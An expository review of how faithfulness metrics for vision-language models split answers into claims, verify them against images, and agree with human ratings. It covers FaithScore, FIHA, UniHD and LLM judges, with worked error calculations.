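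*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to hallucination in vision-language models. Like POPE, it asks the model questions about an image instead of dividing an answer the model has already written, but its questions cover attributes and relations as well as objects. Software extracts these from a caption or the image and inserts them into fixed templates, without using a large language model. When people checked the question-answer pairs for MSCOCO photographs, 98.2% of the pairs built from images and 96.0% of those built from captions were correct.

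FIHA then arranges the questions into trees. The root asks whether an object exists, and the leaves ask about its attributes and relations. For the sofa photograph, one root might be "Is there any cat?" with "What color is the cat?" as a leaf. If the model gets the root wrong, FIHA counts every question in that tree as wrong, whatever the model answered. A model that denies there is a cat and then says the cat is black gets no credit for the color. (The paper's introduction says that dependent questions "should be skipped", which would normally mean leaving them out of the denominator, but the method it describes counts them as errors.)

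This rule lowered the accuracy of all seven models that Yan and colleagues tested. The reported drop was 2.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 6.0% for GPT-4V, 29.6% for mPLUG-Owl and 62.6% for MiniGPT-4. Models that often fail on the root questions lose the most, because each failure also cancels correct answers further down the tree. The exact sizes are less certain, because the paper is inconsistent about MiniGPT-4, whose loss of precision is 11.0% in the text but 51.8% in the table.

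For a free answer, the two rules create different incentives. Suppose the model had added that the dog on the sofa was old and fluffy. If the metric skips dependent claims, the score stays at 2/3, so the model is not penalized for adding details about an invented dog. If the metric counts them as false, the score falls from 2/5 to 2/7. Counting them as false seems closer to what a hallucination score should do, since the reader has received more false information.

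But counting dependent claims as false also multiplies the verifier's mistakes. If the photograph does show a black dog on a red sofa, and the verifier wrongly rejects only "there is a dog", a flawless answer scores 4/5 when the metric treats claims as independent, 2/3 when it skips the dependent ones, and 2/5 when it counts them as false. LLaVA-1.5 misjudged about 15% of claims in Jing and colleagues' tests, so such errors would not be rare. The stricter rule therefore needs a verifier that is very reliable on whether objects exist.

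### Claims judged separately and together

Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove information that the verifier needs. The data used by Vethiappan and colleagues include the sentence "A person is walking their dog while skating." A decomposer might split it into "a person is walking their dog" and "a person is skating". Both claims are true of a photograph in which one person skates and another walks a dog, but the original sentence is false.

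Vethiappan and colleagues measured what happens when a verifier loses this context. They tested two open vision-language models, each with about eight billion parameters, on visual entailment, in which a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The test set had 17,901 pairs of photographs and sentences. In one condition, the model judged each claim separately and a fixed rule combined the verdicts. The sentence counted as supported if every claim was supported, as contradicted if any claim was contradicted, and as undecided otherwise. Compared with judging the whole sentence at once, this method corrected 468 errors but introduced 644 new ones, lowering accuracy by about one percentage point.

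In another condition, the model saw all the claims at once and was told that they were parts of one statement. The best accuracy was 0.757, against 0.754 for the undivided sentence. When the model divided the sentence itself and judged the parts in the same response, accuracy reached 0.765. Keeping the claims together therefore removed the harm from dividing the sentence, but was only slightly better than not dividing it. The methods failed on different cases, however. Judging the claims together and judging the whole sentence gave different results for 2,367 pairs, and a small classifier trained on the predictions from all the methods reached an accuracy of 0.803.

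These results don't transfer directly to FaithScore, which also judges claims separately. The experiment's combining rule lets one mistaken "contradicted" verdict change the label of a whole sentence. FaithScore takes an average, so one mistaken verdict among ten claims moves the score by 0.1. On the other hand, long answers, with many claims that refer to one another, could suffer more than the test sentences did. Nearly two thirds of those sentences contained only one claim, and separate judging fell behind the other methods as soon as a sentence had two. A cautious design would keep a verdict for each claim but show the verifier the full sentence it came from.

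### What the decomposer gets wrong

Besides repeating or omitting claims, a decomposer can invent them. Jing and colleagues had ChatGPT decompose 100 samples from their human evaluation and found that 2% of the resulting claims were invented. The answers in that evaluation contained 11.3 claims on average, so that is roughly one invented claim in every four or five answers. When the image does not support an invented claim, the model loses points for something it did not write.

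One of the examples in FaithScore's prompt contains an invention of this kind. Its text describes motorcyclists parked outside "a Polish gathering spot for women". The claims that ChatGPT is given to imitate include "There is women" and "The woman is in a spot", although the text mentions only whom the place is for. If the photograph showed no women, both claims would count against a correct caption.

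The 2% figure does not cover omissions or duplicates, which can matter more. For the answer "The two suitcases in the image are black", ChatGPT wrote "There are two suitcases" twice and "The suitcases are black" once. Jing and colleagues wanted annotators to delete the repeated claim and add the missing one, "There are suitcases." If the image actually showed three black suitcases, ChatGPT's version would score 1/3. Deleting the duplicate would raise the score to 1/2, and adding the missing claim would raise it to 2/3, even though the answer still contains the same single error. Near-duplicates are harder to catch than exact ones. For example, the annotation interface shows both "The skateboard is positioned on a ramp" and "The skateboard is on a ramp" as claims from one sub-sentence.

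At least some duplicates can be avoided. In an expert review of questions for 30 prompts, Cho and colleagues found that 97.5% of their graph method's questions were unique, compared with 65.4% for TIFA, an earlier method that generates questions without a graph.

Jing and colleagues also provide indirect evidence of how much these errors matter. They calculated FaithScore once from ChatGPT's claims and once from annotators' corrected versions, then compared both scores with human ratings of faithfulness. With LLaVA-1.5 as the verifier, using the corrected claims raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.58. With the weakest verifier, a version of OFA, it stayed at about 0.32. Corrected claims apparently help only when the verifier is good enough. The annotators had also corrected which sub-sentences counted as descriptive, so the gain is not due to better decomposition alone.

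Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check for *OmniHallu*, a system for detecting hallucinations in text, images, video and audio. They compared claims written by GPT-4.1 with human reference claims for 300 samples.

| Material | Coverage (higher is better) | Redundancy (lower is better) | Agreement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Video | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.88 |
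| Audio | 0.89 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.88 |

Coverage of 0.96 suggests that GPT-4.1 missed about one reference claim in 25 for images. Redundancy of 1.08 probably means that it produced 8% more claims than necessary. These results are good, but the benchmark's image descriptions were short. They averaged 4.2 claims, fewer than half as many as the answers in Jing and colleagues' evaluation. The benchmark also kept only samples on which three annotators fully agreed, which excluded about 24% of the original material. If the 300 samples came from what remained, they were relatively clear cases.

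Smaller decomposers seem to omit more than they add. Vethiappan and colleagues had three language models divide the same 100 sentences into claims, and one of the researchers checked the results. Qwen2.5-32B added nothing to 98 sentences and fully covered 96, while Llama-3.1-8B added nothing to 95 but fully covered only 88. An omitted claim is easy to overlook because the score still looks normal, even though it rises if the missing claim was false and falls if it was true.

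Yang and colleagues argue that decomposition is the main bottleneck in their system. When they removed decomposition for image descriptions, macro-F1, which averages performance on hallucinated and sound claims, fell from 82.95 to 75.02. Removing the vote among several verifiers lowered it only to 77.64. So dividing the text helps their detector considerably. The experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of the division, because it compared having claims with having none, rather than good claims with bad ones. A system without claims is also at a disadvantage when the test scores each claim.

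### Should every claim count the same?

Even though FaithScore weights claims equally, a mistake about an object lowers the score more when more claims mention that object. In the five-claim version of the sofa answer, mistaking the cat for a dog lowers the score by 0.6, while getting the sofa's color wrong would lower it by 0.2.

An alternative is to weight claims by how serious the error is. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built both kinds of score for a stress test that automatically alters images and questions to provoke hallucinations. For an answer with *n* claims *c<sub>i</sub>*, the two scores are

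$$\text{BHR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c_i \text{ is unsupported or contradicted}] \qquad \text{SHR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(c_i)$$

BHR, the breakdown hallucination rate, counts every bad claim equally. SHR, the structured hallucination rate, weights each claim by its severity *s(c<sub>i</sub>)*, a score between 0 and 1 from a GPT-based judge. Suppose an answer has ten claims and one is false. BHR is 0.10 whether the false claim is about a shade of green or an invented person. If the judge rated the shade 0.2 and the person 1, SHR would be 0.02 for the shade and 0.10 for the person.

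The severity ratings did not bring the scores closer to human judgement. The correlation with human annotators was 0.344 for SHR and 0.356 for BHR. It was much higher, at 0.574, when a GPT-based judge rated the severity of the whole answer from 0 to 10 without dividing it into claims. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people judge severity from an overall impression.

However, the comparison between the two claim scores does not isolate the effect of weighting. SHR also uses a GPT-based judge to divide the answer and check the claims, whereas BHR uses other language-processing tools and fixed rules, and these differences could have cancelled any benefit from the weights. The benchmark also favors whole-answer scores, because 900 of its 2,170 questions call for a yes or no and many others need only a word or two, such as the color of a car. Weights make little difference when an answer contains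 one claim. A better experiment would keep the claims and verdicts of long descriptions fixed and change only the weights.

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting questions instead of claims. Annotators rated each question's risk from 1 to 5 according to the harm a wrong answer could do, with the question about the car's color rated 1. Each answer's score then counts in proportion to its question's risk. This raised the correlation of the whole-answer rating from 0.574 to 0.602, but SHR's correlation barely changed, at 0.350, and BHR's fell to 0.330. Because a risk weight applies to the whole answer, it cannot separate a serious error from a trivial one within that answer.

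Severity also depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone allergic to cats would care most about the animal on the sofa, while someone shopping for furniture would care about the color. Assigning one severity to each claim requires an assumption about the reader, and that assumption may differ between judges. Equal weights are crude, but they let anyone recompute the score from the list of verdicts.

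## How is each claim checked against the image?

After an answer is split into claims, a verifier decides which of them the image supports. This task, which Vethiappan and colleagues use in their experiments, is called visual entailment. It is based on a text task in which a system decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, but with an image in place of the first sentence. For example, a photograph of a black cat on a red sofa entails "There is a cat", contradicts "There is a dog" and leaves "The cat is three years old" undecided.

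Jing and colleagues asked most of their verifiers for a plain yes or no because FaithScore needs only two outcomes. Any vision-language model can act as the verifier with this kind of prompt, without further training. However, the model has to choose even when it cannot tell which answer is right, and the output does not distinguish a guess from a confident verdict.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, put "True or False?" before each claim and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. A claim passes only if "True" is more probable than "False" by at least a margin that the developer sets. A wider margin lets fewer false claims through, but it also rejects more true ones.

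### Seven verifiers on 1,380 claims

Jing and colleagues tested their verifiers on claims from answers by LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Annotators could rewrite claims as they worked, so the researchers kept only the 1,380 claims that all three annotators had labelled and took the majority label as correct.

| Verifier | Accuracy on LLaVA's answers | Accuracy on InstructBLIP's answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
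| LLaVA | 67.3% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 78.6% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| OFA, trained on visual entailment | 81.1% | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| OFA, trained on questions about images | 84.5% | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| BLIP-2, larger version | 82.4% | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| mPLUG | 85.0% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 85.1% |

These accuracies are less impressive because most of the claims were true. Jing and colleagues report human scores of 0.77 for LLaVA and 0.78 for InstructBLIP. If those are the shares of claims that the annotators accepted, a program that always answered yes would be right about 78% of the time. The smaller BLIP-2 did no better than that, while LLaVA-1.5 made about a third fewer errors.

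LLaVA did much worse than a program that always answers yes, so it must have rejected at least 13% of the true claims. This is surprising because an early LLaVA answered yes to 95% of POPE's questions when the absent objects were chosen at random. How often a model answers yes to one kind of yes-or-no question evidently doesn't predict how often it will answer yes to another.

### What the verifier's errors do to a score

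A simple calculation shows how a verifier's errors change a faithfulness score. The calculation is not from Jing and colleagues, although it uses their figures. Let *s* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the rate at which the verifier accepts supported claims, and *b* the rate at which it accepts false ones. The expected score is

$$E[\hat{s}] = s \cdot a + (1 - s) \cdot b$$

With a perfect verifier, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the score equals *s*. Suppose that LLaVA-1.5's error rate of about 15% applies equally to true and false claims, so that *a* is 0.85 and *b* is 0.15. A model whose claims are 95% true then scores 0.815, and one whose claims are 80% true scores 0.71. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 0.15 to 0.105 because the verifier's errors multiply every difference by *a* − *b*. Testing on more images would reduce the random variation in the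 scores but would not correct these errors.

Under these assumptions, no model could score above 0.85 on average, even with flawless answers. But Jing and colleagues report 0.94 for both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on short captions, and 0.88 for GPT-4V and 0.89 for Gemini on longer answers, so the errors cannot be both symmetric and constant. On the short captions, the verifier must have accepted at least 94% of the true claims, unless it accepted a larger share of false claims than of true ones.

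One possible explanation is that the verifier is lenient everywhere. If it accepted 95% of true claims, an overall accuracy of 85% on the labelled claims would mean that it also accepted about half of the false ones. The models with 95% and 80% true claims would then score 0.93 and 0.86, so the verifier would overrate the weaker model and reduce the difference between the two by more than half.

Another explanation is that the error rates depend on the material. A short caption usually names the main objects, which are easy to confirm, while a long answer also mentions small or partly hidden things. The published figures fit this explanation better. On the answers that people had annotated, the automatic scores were 0.70 for LLaVA and 0.72 for InstructBLIP, lower than the human scores of 0.77 and 0.78. Combining these numbers with LLaVA-1.5's accuracy gives an *a* of about 0.86 for both models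 and a *b* of about 0.16 for LLaVA and 0.21 for InstructBLIP. These do not look like the rates of a lenient verifier, though the estimates are rough because they assume that LLaVA-1.5 produced the automatic scores and that the recognizer and decomposer added little error.

A developer who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the calculation:

$$s = \frac{\hat{s} - b}{a - b}$$

With *a* at 0.85 and *b* at 0.15, the correction brings a score of 0.71 back to 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if someone has measured both rates on similar answers, and measuring *b* takes a lot of labeling because false claims are rarer. If 22% of claims are false, annotators have to label about 900 claims to find 200 false ones.

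### When the verifier shares a model's blind spots

These errors don't change the ranking of models as long as *a* and *b* are the same for every model. That is doubtful when the verifier resembles one of the models it grades. LLaVA-1.5 was both FaithScore's verifier and its highest-scoring open model. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 describes a desk and adds a keyboard that isn't there, because desks with monitors usually have one. When the same model checks the claim "There is a keyboard", the same association may lead it to accept the claim.

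The effect on a ranking could be large. Suppose 80% of the claims from each of two models are true, and a verifier accepts 85% of the true claims from either one. If it accepts 15% of the first model's false claims but 50% of the second's, the first model scores 0.71 and the second 0.78. The second would still lead, with 0.76, if only 75% of its claims were true.

Jing and colleagues argue that verification should be less prone to hallucination because it calls for a short judgement, and models hallucinate less in short responses than in long ones. They cite their own finding that scores fall as answers get longer and mention more objects. This evidence is partly circular, because FaithScore produced those scores with the verifier in question. But Kaul and colleagues give an example of a model that denied seeing apples or oranges and then included both in its description, which shows that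 a model can judge correctly what it describes incorrectly.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They had LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, write detailed captions, and people marked which of the mentioned objects were hallucinations. The researchers then compared four ways of detecting those objects automatically:

- the probability that LLaVA-NeXT had given to the object's name while writing
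- how often the object appeared in 40 other captions that LLaVA-NeXT wrote for the same image
- a separate object detector
- asking LLaVA-NeXT, "Is there a … in the photo?" without showing it the caption

The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where 50% is guessing. Asking a separate question about each object scored 81.4%, compared with 73.5% for the repeated captions, 61.5% for the object detector and 57.5% for the word probabilities. The two methods that relied on the caption-writing process could not detect hallucinations in long captions after about 190 tokens (words or parts of words). Lee and colleagues suggest that as a model writes a long text, it relies more on what it has already written and less on the image. Asking about one object at a time removes the influence of the earlier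 text.

So a model can catch many of its own errors, but it cannot catch nearly all of them without wrongly flagging many real objects. To flag 95% of the hallucinated objects using the separate question, it would also have had to flag 72% of the real ones.

How a model checks its own captions also affects whether they become more factual. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4V to look at an image, find the errors in its own caption and rewrite it. The captions' factuality score fell from 77.1 to 72.3 after one round and to 69.8 after three. In another test, LLaVA-NeXT-7B judged the claims in its own captions one at a time, and a language model used the verdicts to rewrite the captions. Factuality rose from 59.9 to 72.2. Weaker verifiers could also improve GPT-4V's captions. When LLaVA-NeXT-7B checked the claims, the captions' factuality rose from 77.1 to 83.3, but they covered less of what was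 in the image.

In Jing and colleagues' comparison, LLaVA correctly judged 67.3% of the claims from its own answers and 67.1% of those from InstructBLIP's, so it was no less accurate overall on its own claims. But those figures mostly reflect how it judged true claims. A verifier could accept far more of its own false claims than another model's and still have nearly the same overall accuracy, if it was also slightly better on its own true claims. A proper test would report *b* separately for each pair of verifier and model.

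### Checking against a reference text as well

If someone has written a careful description of the image, a verifier can also compare each claim with that text, as FActScore compares claims with Wikipedia. In a metric by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o divides a caption into claims and judges each one using both the image and a human-written reference caption. The score is the share of claims it judges true. They paired this with a coverage metric, which measures how well a language model can answer questions about the image from the caption alone.

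To compare the three kinds of evidence, researchers captioned 100 images with both LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP and asked people which caption in each pair was more factual. They then removed pairs of similar quality and calculated how well each metric's rankings matched people's choices.

| Evidence for the verifier | Metric | Rank correlation, two models | Rank correlation with human-written captions added |
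|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | FaithScore | 0.625 | not given |
| Reference text only | FActScore | 0.679 | 0.183 |
| Image and reference text | Lee and colleagues | 0.702 | 0.614 |

The metrics are close in the two-model comparison, and with at most 100 pairs, a lead of 0.02 or even 0.08 could be due to chance. The third metric uses GPT-4o, so the metrics differ in more than the evidence they use. If Lee and colleagues ran FaithScore with its usual verifier, LLaVA-1.5, then that model was used to grade its own captions against a competitor's.

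For the last column, Lee and colleagues added captions that people had written in a different style from the references. These were clearly more accurate than the models' captions, but the metric that used only the reference text gave them low scores, and its correlation fell sharply. A verifier without the image cannot confirm a correct detail that the reference omits, such as a scratch on the sofa.

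GPT-4o was not an accurate verifier even when given both sources. In another test, Lee and colleagues used their metric to score detailed human captions and versions with planted errors. The original captions scored only 62.8. An answer with no false claims should score *a*, so if the human captions were right, GPT-4o rejected more than a third of the true claims. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its limited understanding of images. The metric still ranked the originals above the three altered versions, which scored 52.3 with an added object, 60.9 with changed attributes and 51.9 with changed spatial relations. CLIPScore and CIDEr both scored the captions with wrong spatial relations slightly higher than the originals.

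A reference can also help a verifier notice what to check. *ClaimDiff-RL*, a 2026 method for training captioning models, uses a judge that lists the differences between a caption and a reference, then checks them against the image. A claim missing from the reference counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that on a set of 160 images, this judge, Gemini 3 Pro, found 1.52 hallucinations per caption and at least one hallucination in 111 captions. When Gemini had no reference and had to split the same captions into claims and check each one, it found 0.97 per caption and at least one in 77 captions.

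The two procedures differed in their instructions as well as their evidence, so the missing reference may not explain the whole drop. The second procedure is close to FaithScore's, so the result is still a warning that a lower hallucination count from a reference-free metric can mean the verifier overlooked errors.

### Giving the verifier tools

Instead of a reference text, a system can give the verifier evidence from specialized software. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built such a system, called UniHD. It works in four steps:

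1. GPT-4V or Gemini extracts claims from the answer.
2. The same model writes questions for the tools that each claim needs. For a claim about an athlete's uniform, it might ask an object detector to find "athlete" and "uniform" and ask separately what color the uniform is.
3. The tools run in parallel. Grounding DINO locates objects, MAERec reads text in the image and a Google search looks up facts about the world. GPT-4V or Gemini itself answers the questions about color, position and action.
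4. The model receives the image, the claims and the evidence, and labels each claim as hallucinatory or not, with a reason.

Because it searches the web, UniHD applies a broader standard than FaithScore. A claim fails if it conflicts with the image or with established knowledge, so UniHD could reject a statement that names the wrong architect for a building. UniHD also judges all the claims from an answer together, so the model can use one claim as context for another.

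To test it, the researchers collected captions and answers from mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and had people label the claims. They report separately how many hallucinated and how many true claims each method recognized, which directly measures *a* and *b*. The last column of the following table applies the error formula to those measurements to give the difference in score between a model whose claims are 95% true and one whose claims are 80% true, a real difference of 0.15.

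| Verifier | True claims accepted (*a*) | False claims accepted (*b*) | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no worked examples | 89.5% | 57.9% | 0.047 |
| Gemini, two worked examples | 84.6% | 33.3% | 0.077 |
| Gemini with UniHD's tools | 83.5% | 27.6% | 0.084 |
| GPT-4V, no worked examples | 76.2% | 25.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-4V, two worked examples | 78.4% | 20.0% | 0.087 |
| GPT-4V with UniHD's tools | 77.7% | 14.7% | 0.095 |

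Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini accepted more than half of the false claims. The tools helped both models reject false claims but slightly reduced the share of true claims they accepted. For Gemini, adding two examples made a bigger difference than the tools did. Even with the best setup, the measured gap between two models would be less than two thirds of the real gap.

A single accuracy number is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of true and false claims as well as on the verifier. Gemini without examples judged about 63% of the claims correctly in this test, where more than half were false. With the same *a* and *b*, it would judge about 79% correctly on a set like Jing and colleagues', where about 78% were true.

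Tools also introduce errors. In Lee and colleagues' test, an object detector alone was much worse at finding hallucinated objects than the model that had written the caption was when asked a simple question. UniHD's answers about attributes come from the same model that makes the final decision, so they do little to correct that model's errors about color or position. In a survey, Chen and colleagues (a different group from UniHD's) identify reliance on external models and limited speed as the main weaknesses of such systems.

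### Audits of newer judges

By 2026, most researchers in this area used general-purpose models as judges and checked a sample of the verdicts by hand. Some of these checks found very high agreement. *HALP* (2026), which predicts hallucinations before a model starts to write, used GPT-4 to label answers and found that GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts in 97% of 200 cases. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about the presence or absence of objects, human labels agreed with those of Qwen3.5-Flash in 95.5% of 200 cases. Judging whether a response affirms or denies an object is a much narrower task than checking every detail in a long description, so these results are only weak evidence of how well a judge would do on free answers.

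In *ClaimDiff-RL*, three experts examined about 300 labels that Gemini 3 Pro had given to claims in detailed captions, covering both hallucinations and omitted facts, and found 87% of the labels correct. But the experts checked only the labels Gemini had issued, so the 87% figure indicates how far to trust an error that Gemini reports, but not how many errors it misses.

In a second test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each counted the hallucinations in 480 captions, which three captioning models had written for the same 160 images. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.377 without a reference caption and 0.537 with one. Two of the most capable models of early 2026 therefore disagreed a good deal about which captions had more errors.

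They also agreed less about better captions. With a reference, the correlation was 0.651 for the initial captioning model and about 0.45 for each of the two versions improved by further training. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to subtler remaining errors. Part of the drop may be statistical, because correlation tends to fall when counts vary less from caption to caption. Either way, a judge that works well on a weak model needs a new audit before it is used on a stronger one.

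*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure. In its benchmark, models describe charts from scientific papers, and GPT-4o grades the descriptions using the chart, an expert's description and a checklist of 11 to 15 items, such as axis labels and colors. People independently graded 120 descriptions from four models. The table shows how many of these descriptions contained each kind of error according to the people, GPT-4o and both.

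| Error | People | GPT-4o | Both | Share of human findings that GPT-4o also found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated content | 30 | 3 | 2 | 7% |
| Wrong number | 55 | 80 | 47 | 85% |
| Color or other attribute given to the wrong element | 68 | 78 | 51 | 75% |
| Missing visual feature | 11 | 110 | 11 | 100% |

GPT-4o found most of the wrong numbers and misplaced attributes, but it recognized invented content in only two of 30 descriptions. Oamen and colleagues conclude that it treats plausible inventions as valid. The checklist may have contributed, because it lists what a description ought to mention, which doesn't include an invented trend line or error bar. The researchers also had to translate the annotators' error codes into GPT-4o's categories, so GPT-4o may have detected some inventions but put them in a different category. A verifier that checks every claim would at least have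 to evaluate each invention. But GPT-4o had both the image and a reliable reference, and its results show that neither guarantees that a judge will detect invented content.

The errors also varied with the model being graded. GPT-4o's overall grades were 15 points lower than the human ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap was 9.4 points for Gemma 3's descriptions and 25.6 for those of GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models. Applying the same correction to every model would therefore leave GPT-5.2's grade too low and Gemma 3's too high. Mistral Large 3's grades for the same descriptions were closer to the human ones, at 9.8 points too low on average.

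The wording of a claim may also affect how well a verifier checks it. For the benchmark, Oamen and colleagues asked eight models questions with false premises. Some questions stated a wrong value, and others took for granted a chart element that didn't exist, such as a benchmark line. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 for resisting wrong values but 0.63 for resisting nonexistent elements, and four other models also scored lower on nonexistent elements. A verifier may likewise reject "There is a bench" more readily than "The dog is under the bench", which takes the bench for granted.

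Adding a "cannot tell" option to the verifier's prompt might not help much either, because a verifier that rarely admits uncertainty would seldom use it. When the researchers blurred a label until nobody could read it and asked what it was, GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the label was unreadable in 8% of cases and gave a specific answer in 96%, sometimes doing both. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it in 71%.

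Judges can also report too many errors. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) studies "mirages", in which a model answers as if it had seen a suitable picture when the one it received was, for example, unrelated to the question. Human annotators found mirages in 24.6% of the audited responses. A judge that saw the images reported 39.0%, and one that read only the text reported 49.0%. Both caught about 96% of the real mirages, but only 60% of the first judge's reports and 48% of the second's were correct. Many false alarms were responses that acknowledged the problem or simply described the picture shown. Before the model was trained to decline, its mirage rate was 74.1% according to the text-only judge, 44.8% according to the judge with the images and 39.4% according to the human annotators.

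## Do the scores agree with human judgement?

A verifier that misjudges some claims may still give higher scores to more faithful answers, because random errors partly cancel out when averaged. Researchers check this with a meta-evaluation, a test of the metric itself. People rate a set of answers, the metric scores the same answers, and a correlation coefficient measures how closely the two sets of numbers agree. The coefficient runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

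Papers in this field usually report up to three coefficients. Pearson's *r* measures how well a straight line fits a plot of scores against ratings. Spearman's rho applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the answers. Kendall's tau compares answers in pairs. If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters order the same way minus the share they order differently.

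### FaithScore's human study

Jing and colleagues compared their scores with human judgement on the same 180 LLaVA and InstructBLIP answers they used to test the recognizer and the verifier. They recruited three native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and screened them with a two-hour qualification test. For every answer, each annotator labelled the sub-sentences, corrected the list of claims and marked the false ones. A fixed rule then converted the share of false claims into a rating from 1 to 5.

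| Mark | False claims | In an answer with 12 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0 |
| 4 | less than a third | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | from a third to a half | 4 to 6 |
| 2 | more than half, but not all | 7 to 11 |
| 1 | all | 12 |

The earlier answer about a man in a green jacket, with three false claims out of nine, would get a 3.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 for the final mark and 0.76 for labelling sub-sentences. Kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so 0.60 may understate how close the marks were. Jing and colleagues then compared the marks with FaithScore and with older metrics.

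| Metric | Pearson's *r* | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| BLEU-4 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| CHAIR, sign reversed | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| CLIPScore | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| SPICE | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| FaithScore | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

METEOR, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 agreed least with human judgement, probably because good answers to an open question can share few words with the reference. CHAIR found only 2.4 objects to check in the average answer, whereas the annotators had 11.3 claims to check.

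### What a correlation of 0.48 means

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in the marks that a straight-line prediction from the metric would explain, which is 23% for FaithScore and 4% for SPICE or CLIPScore. If scores and marks both followed a bell curve, a metric with a correlation of 0.48 would put two randomly chosen answers in the right order about 66% of the time, compared with 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 50% for guessing.

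FaithScore is clearly better than the older metrics on these answers, but it is unreliable for any single comparison. Its correlation with human judgement is 0.48, but with 180 answers, random variation alone means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.59. *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025), which uses FaithScore to evaluate a training method, describes the correlation as "strong", though most statisticians would probably call it moderate.

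The result also depends heavily on the verifier. The full results from Jing and colleagues add a third verifier to the two mentioned earlier, and cover both ChatGPT's claims and the claims as corrected by annotators.

| Verifier | Accuracy on single claims | *r* with ChatGPT's claims | *r* with corrected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA, trained on visual entailment | 79.4% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| BLIP-2, larger version | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
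| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.1% | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The best and worst verifiers differ by less than six points of accuracy, but using corrected claims raises the correlation with human judgement from 0.32 to 0.58. A stronger verifier might therefore raise the correlation well above the published figure.

Kendall's tau is normally smaller than Spearman's rho, often by a quarter or a third, but FaithScore's tau is 0.48 and its rho is 0.38. The same reversal appears for SPICE and for all the other versions of FaithScore in the paper, but not for the remaining metrics. This is mathematically possible, and the paper does not explain it. Swapping the two values in the affected rows would make the ratio of tau to rho look normal throughout, so they may have been entered in the wrong columns, but that is only a guess. Given this doubt, Pearson's *r* is safer to quote.

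### Marks made with the metric's own recipe

Like FaithScore, the annotators skipped the analytical text, judged claims that ChatGPT had drafted and gave every claim equal weight. They never gave an overall opinion of how faithful an answer was. The study therefore mainly tests whether software can carry out the procedure as people would, and provides much less evidence that the procedure measures what people mean by faithfulness.

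The score and the human mark use the same definition, so any flaw in it affects both and cannot lower the correlation. For example, an invented person in the analytical text changes neither the score nor the mark, and an invented bench that appears in four legitimate claims counts four times in both. CLIPScore and SPICE lacked this advantage because they were not designed to estimate the share of true claims.

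Given this advantage, 0.48 is lower than one might expect, partly because the five marks are coarse. An answer with 12 claims earns a 4 whether it has one error or three, but a 5 if it has none. If every answer had 12 claims and each claim had a 22% chance of being false, close to the average in the study, a metric that reproduced the annotators' verdicts perfectly would correlate with the marks at only about 0.86. Real answers vary more, so the true maximum may be different. But the coarse scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.86 and 0.58, the result with corrected claims. Most of the rest must come from the verifier's mistakes and disagreement among the annotators.

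Other studies have similar limits. Uppaal and colleagues annotated 300 examples themselves to test how well AI judges rate the visual faithfulness of reasoning steps. People who helped to write a definition are likely to apply it consistently, but their ratings don't show whether others would apply it the same way. In a more independent test, people would rate answers without first seeing a list of claims.

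### Five hundred detailed captions

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Painting with Words*. Their metric, DCScore, divides a detailed caption into small claims, as FaithScore does, but also gives credit for covering what a human-written reference mentions. To evaluate it, they collected 500 captions from different models and had experienced annotators rate them. FaithScore agreed with the human ratings much less than it had in its own study.

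| Metric | *r* with marks for faithfulness (Jing and colleagues) | *r* with ratings of detailed captions (Ye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | not tested | 0.05 |
| FaithScore | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| CLIPScore | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| SPICE | 0.20 | 0.22 |
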